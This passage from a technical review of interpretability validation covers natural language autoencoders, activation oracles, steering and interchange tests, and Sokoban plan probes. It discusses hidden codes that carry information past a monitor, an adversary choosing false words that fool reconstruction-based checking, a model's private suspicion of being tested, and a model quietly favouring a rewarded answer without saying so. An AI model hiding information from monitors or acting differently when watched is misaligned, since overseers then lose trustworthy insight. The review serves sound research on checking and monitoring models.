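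Denamganaï found the same pattern with a different test on a released NLA. The test paired the NLA's description of an activation with an alternative, ran both through the reconstructor, and picked the one whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. When the alternative described a different activation, the test picked the NLA's description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is consistent with guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. A human monitor would be in a worse position, since they can't compare anything with the real activation.

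### Private codes

The sandbox can show whether false claims carry hidden information, because its true content is known exactly. Each story fills a fixed template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small transformer learns to predict the stories, and a verbalizer and reconstructor then learn to describe its activations.

In all five runs with standard training, Dingeto found private codes, false words that the reconstruction depends on, like the hypothetical "apple" and "pear" descriptions. The share of grounded claims in the affected slots exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. In a second, marketplace scenario, one code appeared in a slot meant for events that the model hadn't read yet. The verbalizer had no information about those events, so the slot was free to carry other information.

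To check whether these were conventions between the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. Grounding in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so a weaker reconstructor doesn't explain the drop.

Nobody has found such codes in a full-size NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points in their descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions, and the resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. The warm start probably helps. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled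 text even as FVE rose.

These tests are good at detecting codes in spelling, word order or phrasing, but are less suited to the codes in the sandbox, because a paraphrase or a French translation of "mirror" still refers to a mirror. Comparing truth with grounding is a better test for the sandbox codes. The released Qwen NLA had so few grounded claims of any kind that there seems to be little room for such codes, although the flip test's low sensitivity is a limitation here too.

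### Training the target model

Dingeto first tried two remedies that didn't work. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims led it to restructure its sentences, and the independent audit showed no improvement. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information from the activations.

The remedy that did work, called RECAP, adds small linear heads to the target model during training. Each head has to predict a chosen fact from the activation, and the model learns from the combined loss

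L = L_language + w · L_heads

where w sets the weight of the heads. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In the sandbox, new probes then recovered these facts perfectly. New verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the chosen facts were whether each of 64 content words had appeared recently. New probes detected whether a word had appeared with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But only 44% of the words that a new verbalizer stated were true, up from 6%. If a probe had been tuned to find the same share of the words, about 80% of its detections would have been correct. False but grounded words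 also remained common.

RECAP has other limits:

- Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads.
- It gave no advantage on words outside the chosen list.
- It can't be added to a model that nobody is going to train further.
- Patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so RECAP can make a fact readable without the model using it.

A developer who is still training a model can use this to make some facts checkable with a probe, but it doesn't help much with validating a decoder on a finished model.

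The sandbox and Pythia results give a strong reason not to use reconstruction as a lie detector. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the false word that gives the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from these false ones with an AUC of 0.95, but without RECAP the probe was at chance.

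### Which claims are more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that readers shouldn't trust individual claims in NLA text, and they looked for signs that a claim is more likely to be true. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. False claims were usually still related to the text, such as one that named the wrong source for the Korean passage.

Repetition was another useful sign that a claim was true. When the NLA was run on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more often true than those that appeared once. A repeated claim can still be false, since the same verbalizer may make the same mistake on several similar activations.

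They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. These trends were noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Deleting a claim tests something different from flipping it. If a description names the wrong Korean king, deleting the name also removes a hint that the text is about Korea, while replacing it with another Korean king keeps the hint. A false detail can therefore score well on a deletion test because its theme is right, whereas a careful flip tests only the detail. This may be why the deletion results look somewhat better for NLAs than the results of Dingeto's audit.

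The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during NLA training. It should have fallen if the reconstruction objective strongly favoured true claims. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the historical period of a text and the methods the model used on maths problems.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

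Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction couldn't verify an explanation even if every claim about the input were true. They imagine describing a state as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, which may be enough for the reconstructor. The second part explains what the state does. Replacing that explanation with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

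They interpret the deletion results the same way: related false claims matter more than unrelated ones because they point to a nearby region of activation space, not because they are partly true. Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input, their results don't show how claims about the model's reasoning affect the reconstructor's output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nothing in the objective requires a description to be faithful, and that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to check with other methods.

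The researchers maintain that NLAs can detect when a model privately suspects it is being tested. NLA descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often on evaluations than in real use. Mentions also rose or fell as predicted when they steered the model towards or away from the suspicion, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This happened even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

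Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same results without any belief about being tested. The comparison with real use included conversations flagged as harmful, which resemble many safety tests, and mentions were low there too. This makes it less likely that the NLA was responding only to harmful subject matter, but benchmark-style formatting could still explain the results. A better test would use real requests that look like exam questions.

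Their objection is a convincing criticism of the score, but it doesn't show that the explanations are false. They suggest reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and marking the explanatory part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. That seems sensible, especially for hidden aims, where there is usually no other record to check against.

### Controls for activation oracles

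A tester can grade an activation oracle's answers for truth but can't run the flip test, because the oracle has no paired reconstructor. The tester needs other controls to check whether an answer depends on the activation.

| Possible fault | Control | Sign of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input text is enough to answer | A reader that gets only the input text | The reader does as well |
| Text inversion | The same nearby tokens after a different earlier context | The answer stays the same when it should change |
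| The oracle uses its own knowledge | The same question without activations | The answer is just as good |
| Vagueness | Grading the answer against unrelated problems | It fits them equally well |

Li and colleagues ran the first control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer given activations and the same base model given only the text both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer averaged 61% and the base model given only the text averaged 68%. Patchscopes did much worse on both models.

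The next experiment tested whether text inversion could explain the verbalizer's success. One model learned to reconstruct the input text from activations, and an ordinary model answered the questions from that reconstruction. Together they scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for the verbalizer, and did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the other types. These questions therefore can't rule out that the verbalizer works by recovering text, though the result doesn't prove that it does. In a further experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from that knowledge.

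A decoder can beat the text-only baseline, depending on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. The NLA revealed something that Qwen couldn't report, but an auditor with a stronger model could have learned more from the text.

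Released oracles did poorly when researchers controlled for text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports results at or near chance on three tasks with this control. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. It also couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user, or identify what was missing from an incomplete logic puzzle. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge.

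Many answers were too vague to grade usefully. In one test of 77 answers about reasoning problems, a language-model judge classed 49.4% as vague or generic. When pushed to be specific, the oracle tended to make confident errors. The question can encourage these errors by suggesting what sort of answer to invent. NLAs avoid this problem.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent these faults. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The text of the first part shouldn't reveal the answer, but its activations plausibly could. They also built AObench, a set of 11 tests that covers hallucination, vagueness, secret words and whether an oracle responds to differences in context when the tokens it reads are identical.

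The new questions raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale adjusted so that 0 is chance. Using activations from several layers, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Hallucination got worse at first, probably because more specific answers have more ways to be wrong, and then improved. It is unclear how much the extra layers helped, because the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial gain from them.

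Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a comparison model that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider it strong evidence because it was an early run. Still, this comparison matters most for monitoring, and a careful version would be more informative than another small gain on the benchmark.

### Confidence in an oracle's answers

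An oracle's probabilities may contain useful information even when its answers look like guesses. On a test of detecting answers biased towards the user, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. It nearly always answered "No", but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. They suggest that this explains much of the earlier failure to detect such bias. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the AUC was only 0.60 in an earlier test on 20 prompts.

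For free-text answers, the tester can sample the oracle several times and keep only the answers that agree. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. When Bauer and colleagues required at least 8 of 10 samples to agree, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions but got 94.3% of those right. Per 100 questions, the filter reduces correct answers from about 47 to 18 and wrong answers from about 53 to 1. An auditor who plans to act on a single answer would probably prefer the filter.

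*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. If the auditor could list the possible answers, scoring each one directly worked best. For free text, agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence and needed only five labelled secret words for tuning. With a labelled calibration set, a rescaled answer probability did as well using the compute of one sample. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

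Agreement shows only that the oracle is consistent. An oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would always agree with itself, and the filter would keep all its answers. A tester should also run the shuffled-activation control and check that a confident answer changes when the activation does.

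## Editing the decoded content to see whether behaviour follows

A rendering can be true, specific and well grounded but describe something the model doesn't seem to use, like the s₂ in the last latent tokens of Liang and Pan's model. To test whether the model uses the decoded content, researchers have to change it inside the model and compare the new output with a prediction.

### The steps and the controls

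With an NLA, the test runs in this order:

1. Write down what the model should output if the rendering is right and the content changes. "A different answer" is too vague.
2. Edit the rendering so that every mention of the content changes and nothing else does.
3. Run the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other.
4. Add the difference to the model's activation at the layer and position that the rendering describes, and let the model continue.
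5. Repeat with controls.

With z for the original text and z′ for the edited one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ discards the size of the original difference. Suppose the activation has length 1 and an edit moves the reconstruction by 0.01. At α = 0.5, the formula scales this difference up fifty times, to a length of 0.5. Editing a claim that hardly affects the reconstruction, like most of those in Dingeto's audit, can therefore still produce a large added vector.

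Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check that would catch this. The tester edits one clause and, if the reconstruction doesn't change, marks that clause as unverified. If it does, the tester steers the model with Δ, the difference between the two reconstructions. It also makes sense to report the length of Δ before rescaling.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| A random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
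| A similar edit to an unrelated part of the rendering | Any rewriting of the text has the effect |
| The same vector at another position or layer | The content has the effect wherever it enters |
| A count of broken or off-topic outputs | Damage to the model passes for the predicted change |

The tester should also choose α on separate prompts. Trying ten strengths and reporting the best one would make chance effects look like successes.

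Other decoders need a different way to make the edit. With a linear probe, the tester can move the activation along the probe's direction. An activation oracle can't turn text back into a vector, so the tester has to take a replacement activation from another run of the model.

### A changed value or a promoted word

Suppose a model correctly answers 14 to (3 + 4) × 2, and an NLA describes one of its activations as holding the sum 7. The tester changes 7 to 11 in the description and steers the model with the difference.

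| New output | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 22 | The model doubled the new sum |
| 11 | The vector made the word "11" more likely |
| 14 | The edit had no effect |
| Something else | The vector disrupted the calculation |

Only an output of 22 supports the claim that the model uses the decoded sum. Under a looser criterion, such as whether the edited number appears in the output, 11 would also count as a success.

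Even an answer of 22 could have another explanation, because the reconstructor is built from a language model. If the description also mentions doubling, the reconstructor could work out 22 and encode that in the vector. To check this, the tester can add the same vector while the model works on (3 + 4) × 5. If the vector changes the sum to 11, the answer should be 55. If it encodes the finished result 22, the answer will probably be 22 again.

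Edits to latent tokens have the same problem. Chang and colleagues rotated an early latent token towards a direction that supports the answer, which changed 21.5% of answers. In another test, they moved it a small step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely, which changed 24.1%. Because both edits push the model towards the answer itself, they show that a latent token can influence the output, but not which intermediate value it holds.

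Chang and colleagues found that only 2.5% of answers changed when they transplanted whole latent sequences from one problem to another, compared with 95.0% when they transplanted written reasoning. They still interpret the latent result as the transfer of a reasoning plan, because the latent transplants scored higher on a measure of movement towards the donor's answer (48.3% against 30.0%). If that measure counts how often the donor's answer became more likely, an arbitrary swap would score about 50%, so the evidence for a transferred plan is weak.

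### Interchange intervention accuracy

Taking the new value from another run removes the need for the reconstructor. This is called an interchange intervention. Gupta and colleagues used it to train their networks, but it can also test a hypothesis about an existing network.

Suppose the model is hypothesized to add the numbers in brackets and then multiply. The base question is (3 + 4) × 2 and the source question is (5 + 6) × 3. Under this hypothesis, replacing the base sum with the source sum gives 11 × 2 = 22. To test this, the tester runs the network on the base question and replaces the activation that supposedly holds the sum with the one from the source run. An answer of 22 agrees with the hypothesis. An answer of 33 would suggest that the activation carries the source's final answer, or the whole source question.

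Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the program agree:

IIA = (pairs where M(b; V ← s) = A(b; v ← s)) / (all pairs)

As in strict training, M(b; V ← s) is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s. A(b; v ← s) is the program's output when the variable v takes its value from s. With (3 + 4) × 2 as the base each time, four swaps might give:

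| Source | Program's output | Network's output | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5 + 6) × 3 | 22 | 22 | Yes |
| (1 + 1) × 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| (2 + 7) × 2 | 18 | 14 | No |
| (6 + 1) × 5 | 14 | 14 | Yes |

The IIA is 75%, but the last pair would agree even if the swap did nothing, because both sums are 7. If the numbers in brackets are drawn at random from 1 to 9, about 7% of pairs have equal sums, so a swap with no effect would still score about 7%.

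This test is more specific than changing the question, as in forward chaining, because it changes one variable and leaves the rest of the base run unchanged. It can also help distinguish between programs that give the same answer. A network that computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 gets 14, as the add-first program does, but it never forms the sum 7, so swaps based on the add-first program should score poorly.

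### The Dallas example

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) set a good standard of comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers whose 30 million features are easier to read, then traced which features contributed to the answer. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin.

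Researchers tested the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". As with 22 in the arithmetic example, the predicted word differs from the injected concept. If the injected features had only promoted their own content, the model might have answered "California".

Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed groups of features without injecting anything. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but had little effect on features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left Texas largely unchanged. Swaps using places that aren't US states needed larger injections to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

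In the Dallas test, the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to match the results. But their method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so some of the agreement before that layer is automatic. They therefore give most weight to the model's final output. Šekrst and Geld treat the test as the best standard available, but note that the manipulated features belong to the substitute model, while the answer comes from the original.

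The swap could also have worked through a simple association between California and Sacramento. Asking for the state's largest city would help rule this out, since the same swap should then produce "Los Angeles". Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then added the resulting difference only at the line break.

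At strengths of 0.5 and above, no second line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may not capture it well.

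Both new endings appear in the edited description, so the vector may just have made those words more likely, as with 11 in the arithmetic example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The delay is slight evidence against it, since we might expect a simple boost at the line break to produce "mouse" at the start of the line rather than at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues controlled for position better when they studied the same couplet in Haiku 3.5. They suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", intervening on one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that Haiku's plan is located there, although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

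Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rescaled to the original length:

h → ‖h‖ · AR(z′)/‖AR(z′)‖

This edit did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. It consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

Direct patching is a harsher test because it discards everything the reconstruction misses, and these NLAs explain only 60% to 80% of the variance. Steering keeps the original activation, and any error common to both reconstructions cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The success on Haiku suggests the layer matters too, but the model and the NLA also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layer.

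### From rewarded to penalized

In the other NLA experiment, the edited text does not contain the predicted output. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a reward function that favours even ones. Without that function, Opus always gives an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in the NLA's descriptions.

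Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the token that closes the reward function. They averaged the differences from five descriptions, added the result at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit doesn't introduce the word "odd" or any particular number. If the vector only promoted the word "penalty", it would not obviously lead to odd numbers. The result fits the description that the model uses information about the reward when it chooses a number.

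However, Opus gives an odd number whenever the reward function is absent. A vector that only blurred the information about the reward could therefore have the same effect as one that turned the reward into a penalty. The random vector controls for general disruption but not for blurring of this specific information. A better test would ask for any whole number. Blurring the reward should then give a mixture of odd and even numbers, but a penalty should give mostly odd ones.

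Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the behaviour is brittle. The share of even answers changes with small details of the prompt, the size of the reward, and numerical differences in how the model runs. They couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface. So the experiment is better evidence about this artificial situation than about how Opus generally responds to rewards.

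### Whether the vector only delivers an instruction

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation of the reward result. Steering may work much like stating in the prompt that even numbers are penalized, because the vector carries whatever information the edit added. On this view, the experiment shows that the model can act on such information, but not that the original activation contained a belief about rewards. A record of the task instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to steering in the same way.

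The tester can check part of this objection. The edit changes "reward" to "penalty" but leaves "even" in both versions, so most of the contribution from "even" should cancel out in the subtraction. The tester could add the same vector to a prompt that rewards multiples of five and in which the user asks for any whole number. If the vector reverses whatever reward the model has represented, multiples of five should become less common. If it carries a complete instruction about even numbers, even numbers should become less common instead. The same reasoning applies to replacing × 2 with × 5 in the arithmetic example.

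The position control is also useful here. An instruction to rhyme with "green" should work at almost any point before the last word, but Lindsey and colleagues' intervention worked only at the line break. They injected features, so an NLA edit would need its own position control.

Neither test can show whether "belief", "suspicion" or "intention" is the right word. For validating a decoder, it is enough to show that the model uses information about which numbers earn a reward.

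### Pathways that are normally inactive

An edit can also produce the predicted output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for patches that replace an activation along a single direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third unit therefore carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

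With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, and the patch transferred it to the dormant second unit.

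Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing "John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimizes the direction for its effect on the output. They searched once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that later layers receive.

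| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

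In the middle column, 0% means no change on average, and figures above 100% mean that the wrong name is now ahead on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the right name, but patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of its preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, which suggests that it does carry the order of the names.

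*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the same mechanism to explain why some small weight edits can change a model's answer about a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test to the third unit alone, which is the direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the small network. Removing its disconnected part reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test appears to reject the correct direction.

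That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction can affect an output that is a single number. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' argument about GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original questions right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they report an IIA of around 85% in their own study of another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that shifts half the preference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone.

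For testing a decoder, the discrepancy between patching one direction and patching the whole component matters more than the label. An NLA edit also adds a single direction, so it could have the same problem. The reconstructor learns to recover activations rather than to change behaviour, so it is less likely than DAS to find such a route, but choosing the layer, position and strength that work best brings back some of the risk.

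A tester can check the vector from an edited description by comparing it with the change an actual prompt produces. For the reward test, they could run a prompt that penalizes even numbers and subtract the original activation from the new one. If the vector from the edited description points in a very different direction from this difference, its effect on the answers is weaker evidence that the description was right.

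### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches for straight directions, but a network could store a sum in a more complicated form. Researchers can allow for this with an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activation into new coordinates. They apply φ to the base and source activations, copy the coordinates for one variable from source to base, and apply the inverse of φ. The network then continues from the resulting activation.

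Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if φ can be any function, because under fairly weak assumptions a suitable φ can match any network to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

In the arithmetic example, if each question has its own activation, φ can identify the question, add 3 and 4 itself, and write 7 into a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return some activation that makes the network output 22. The IIA could then reach 100% even though the network never added anything.

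In practice, Sutter and colleagues found that with flexible maps, randomly initialized language models reached an IIA of 100% on the task of choosing between two names. The method also succeeded on trained Pythia models that were too small to solve the task. Random networks scored over 80% on a different task about whether pairs of objects are equal. An earlier finding that the first layer fitted the algorithm best disappeared once the maps were flexible enough.

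Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem but may miss information that the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complicated one with a higher score. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score on the Pythia models. An IIA score therefore means little without a description of the map and the score on an untrained network.

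A verbalizer and reconstructor together also form a very flexible map from activations to text and back. The proof doesn't apply to them directly, because their training doesn't reward successful interventions, but it would become more relevant if a developer trained a reconstructor to steer well. The obvious control would then be a model that can't do the task. If changing 7 to 11 in the decoded text produced 22 in a network that can't multiply, the reconstructor must have done the multiplication.

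### When an edit fails

If the answer to (3 + 4) × 2 stays at 14 after the edit, the rendering may be wrong, but there are several other possible explanations.

| Possible reason | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The reconstruction hardly responds to the edit | Measure Δ before rescaling |
| The added vector is too weak | Increase α while the output stays coherent |
| The layer or position is wrong | Try others, including direct swaps from real runs |
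| The model holds a second copy of the value | Change several positions at once |
| A backup component restores the answer | Look for components that become active only after the edit |
| The model doesn't use the value | Rule out the reasons above |

Makelov and colleagues note that overwriting a real feature might leave the output unchanged because of second copies or backup components. For example, the direct patch on Opus 4.6 failed to change the rhyme, although steering at the same token and layer did change it. Someone who had tried only direct patching could have wrongly concluded that the line break played no part in the rhyme.

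A failed edit is more informative when an interchange intervention works at the same layer and position. Suppose swapping in the activation from (5 + 6) × 3 changes the answer from 14 to 22, but editing 7 to 11 in the description leaves it at 14. The model then seems to use a sum at that point, and the fault is probably in the description or the reconstructor. If both interventions fail, the description could still be correct about what the activation contains, but the tester has no evidence that the model uses that information there.

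## Checking decoded pictures, boards and plans

Some decoders produce visual output, such as a game board, route or image, instead of text. People may accept it because it looks right, so it needs the same checks as text. The best-tested example comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers can compare a decoded plan with the moves that follow.

### A map of arrows from a Sokoban network

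In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network called DRC that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. DRC has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

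The decoder is a linear probe that takes the 32 numbers for one square and outputs one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. One version predicts which way a box will next leave the square, and another predicts the direction of the agent's next step onto it. Running the box probe on every square gives a map of arrows, and a trail of arrows from a box to a target is a decoded plan. The correct labels come from the moves the agent makes in the rest of the game.

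The correct answer for many squares is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If "never" were correct for 90 squares out of 100, a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which is the average of separate scores for the five answers. The score for each answer combines the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct with the share of its true cases that the probe finds. The probe that always answers "never" would score about 0.95 for that answer and 0 for each direction, so its macro F1 would be about 0.19.

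As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the activations, and it did far worse than the probes on activations. Giving the probes a 3 × 3 patch instead of a single square helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on activations, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

This baseline is easy to beat because one square of the raw board contains very little information about future moves. A large network given the whole board would do much better, since it could learn to solve the level. The single-square probe can't do that because it has only 160 parameters and no access to the rest of the board. It also handles each square separately, so it can't add an arrow to complete a path. When the decoded arrows form a connected route, the connection must come from the network's activations.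 For the same reason, any gaps remain visible, and some decoded plans lacked a necessary arrow.

A subtler problem is that the scoring compares the map with the moves the agent eventually makes, not with the plan the network holds at the time. In one level, the map first showed a direct route that wouldn't work, then a longer one that worked. A probe that correctly decoded the first plan would score lower. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, macro F1 rose over the 15 extra runs through the layers. This fits a plan that improves with more computation, so a low early score doesn't show that the decoder is wrong.

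### Redirecting the agent

Testing a decoded board by editing it goes back to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers decoded the board state from the model's activations, edited that state there, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the edited board. Bush and colleagues did the same with plans, changing the 32 numbers for a square by adding the probe's vector for the answer they wanted.

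Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of level with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by either route. Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The edit added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction to one square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from randomly initialized probes.

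| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly have a specific effect. But random vectors also sent the agent or box the long way in about 30% of cases at most layers, and their success varied widely between sets. With only two routes, anything that disrupts the short one can produce the predicted behaviour. Levels with three routes would test this more specifically, because the edit would have to select one of the two remaining routes.

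The edit marked only one square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded map changed to show the whole long route. This makes it less likely that the edit just forced a series of individual moves.

### Harder levels

The shortcut levels are simple, and the edits covered several squares at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on hard levels that require long-term planning. It left out the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming. The box probe had an F1 of 86.4% and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

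Adding a fixed vector, as Bush and colleagues did, was not enough to change behaviour on these levels. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value α. With p for the probe's vector and h for the activation, the edit is

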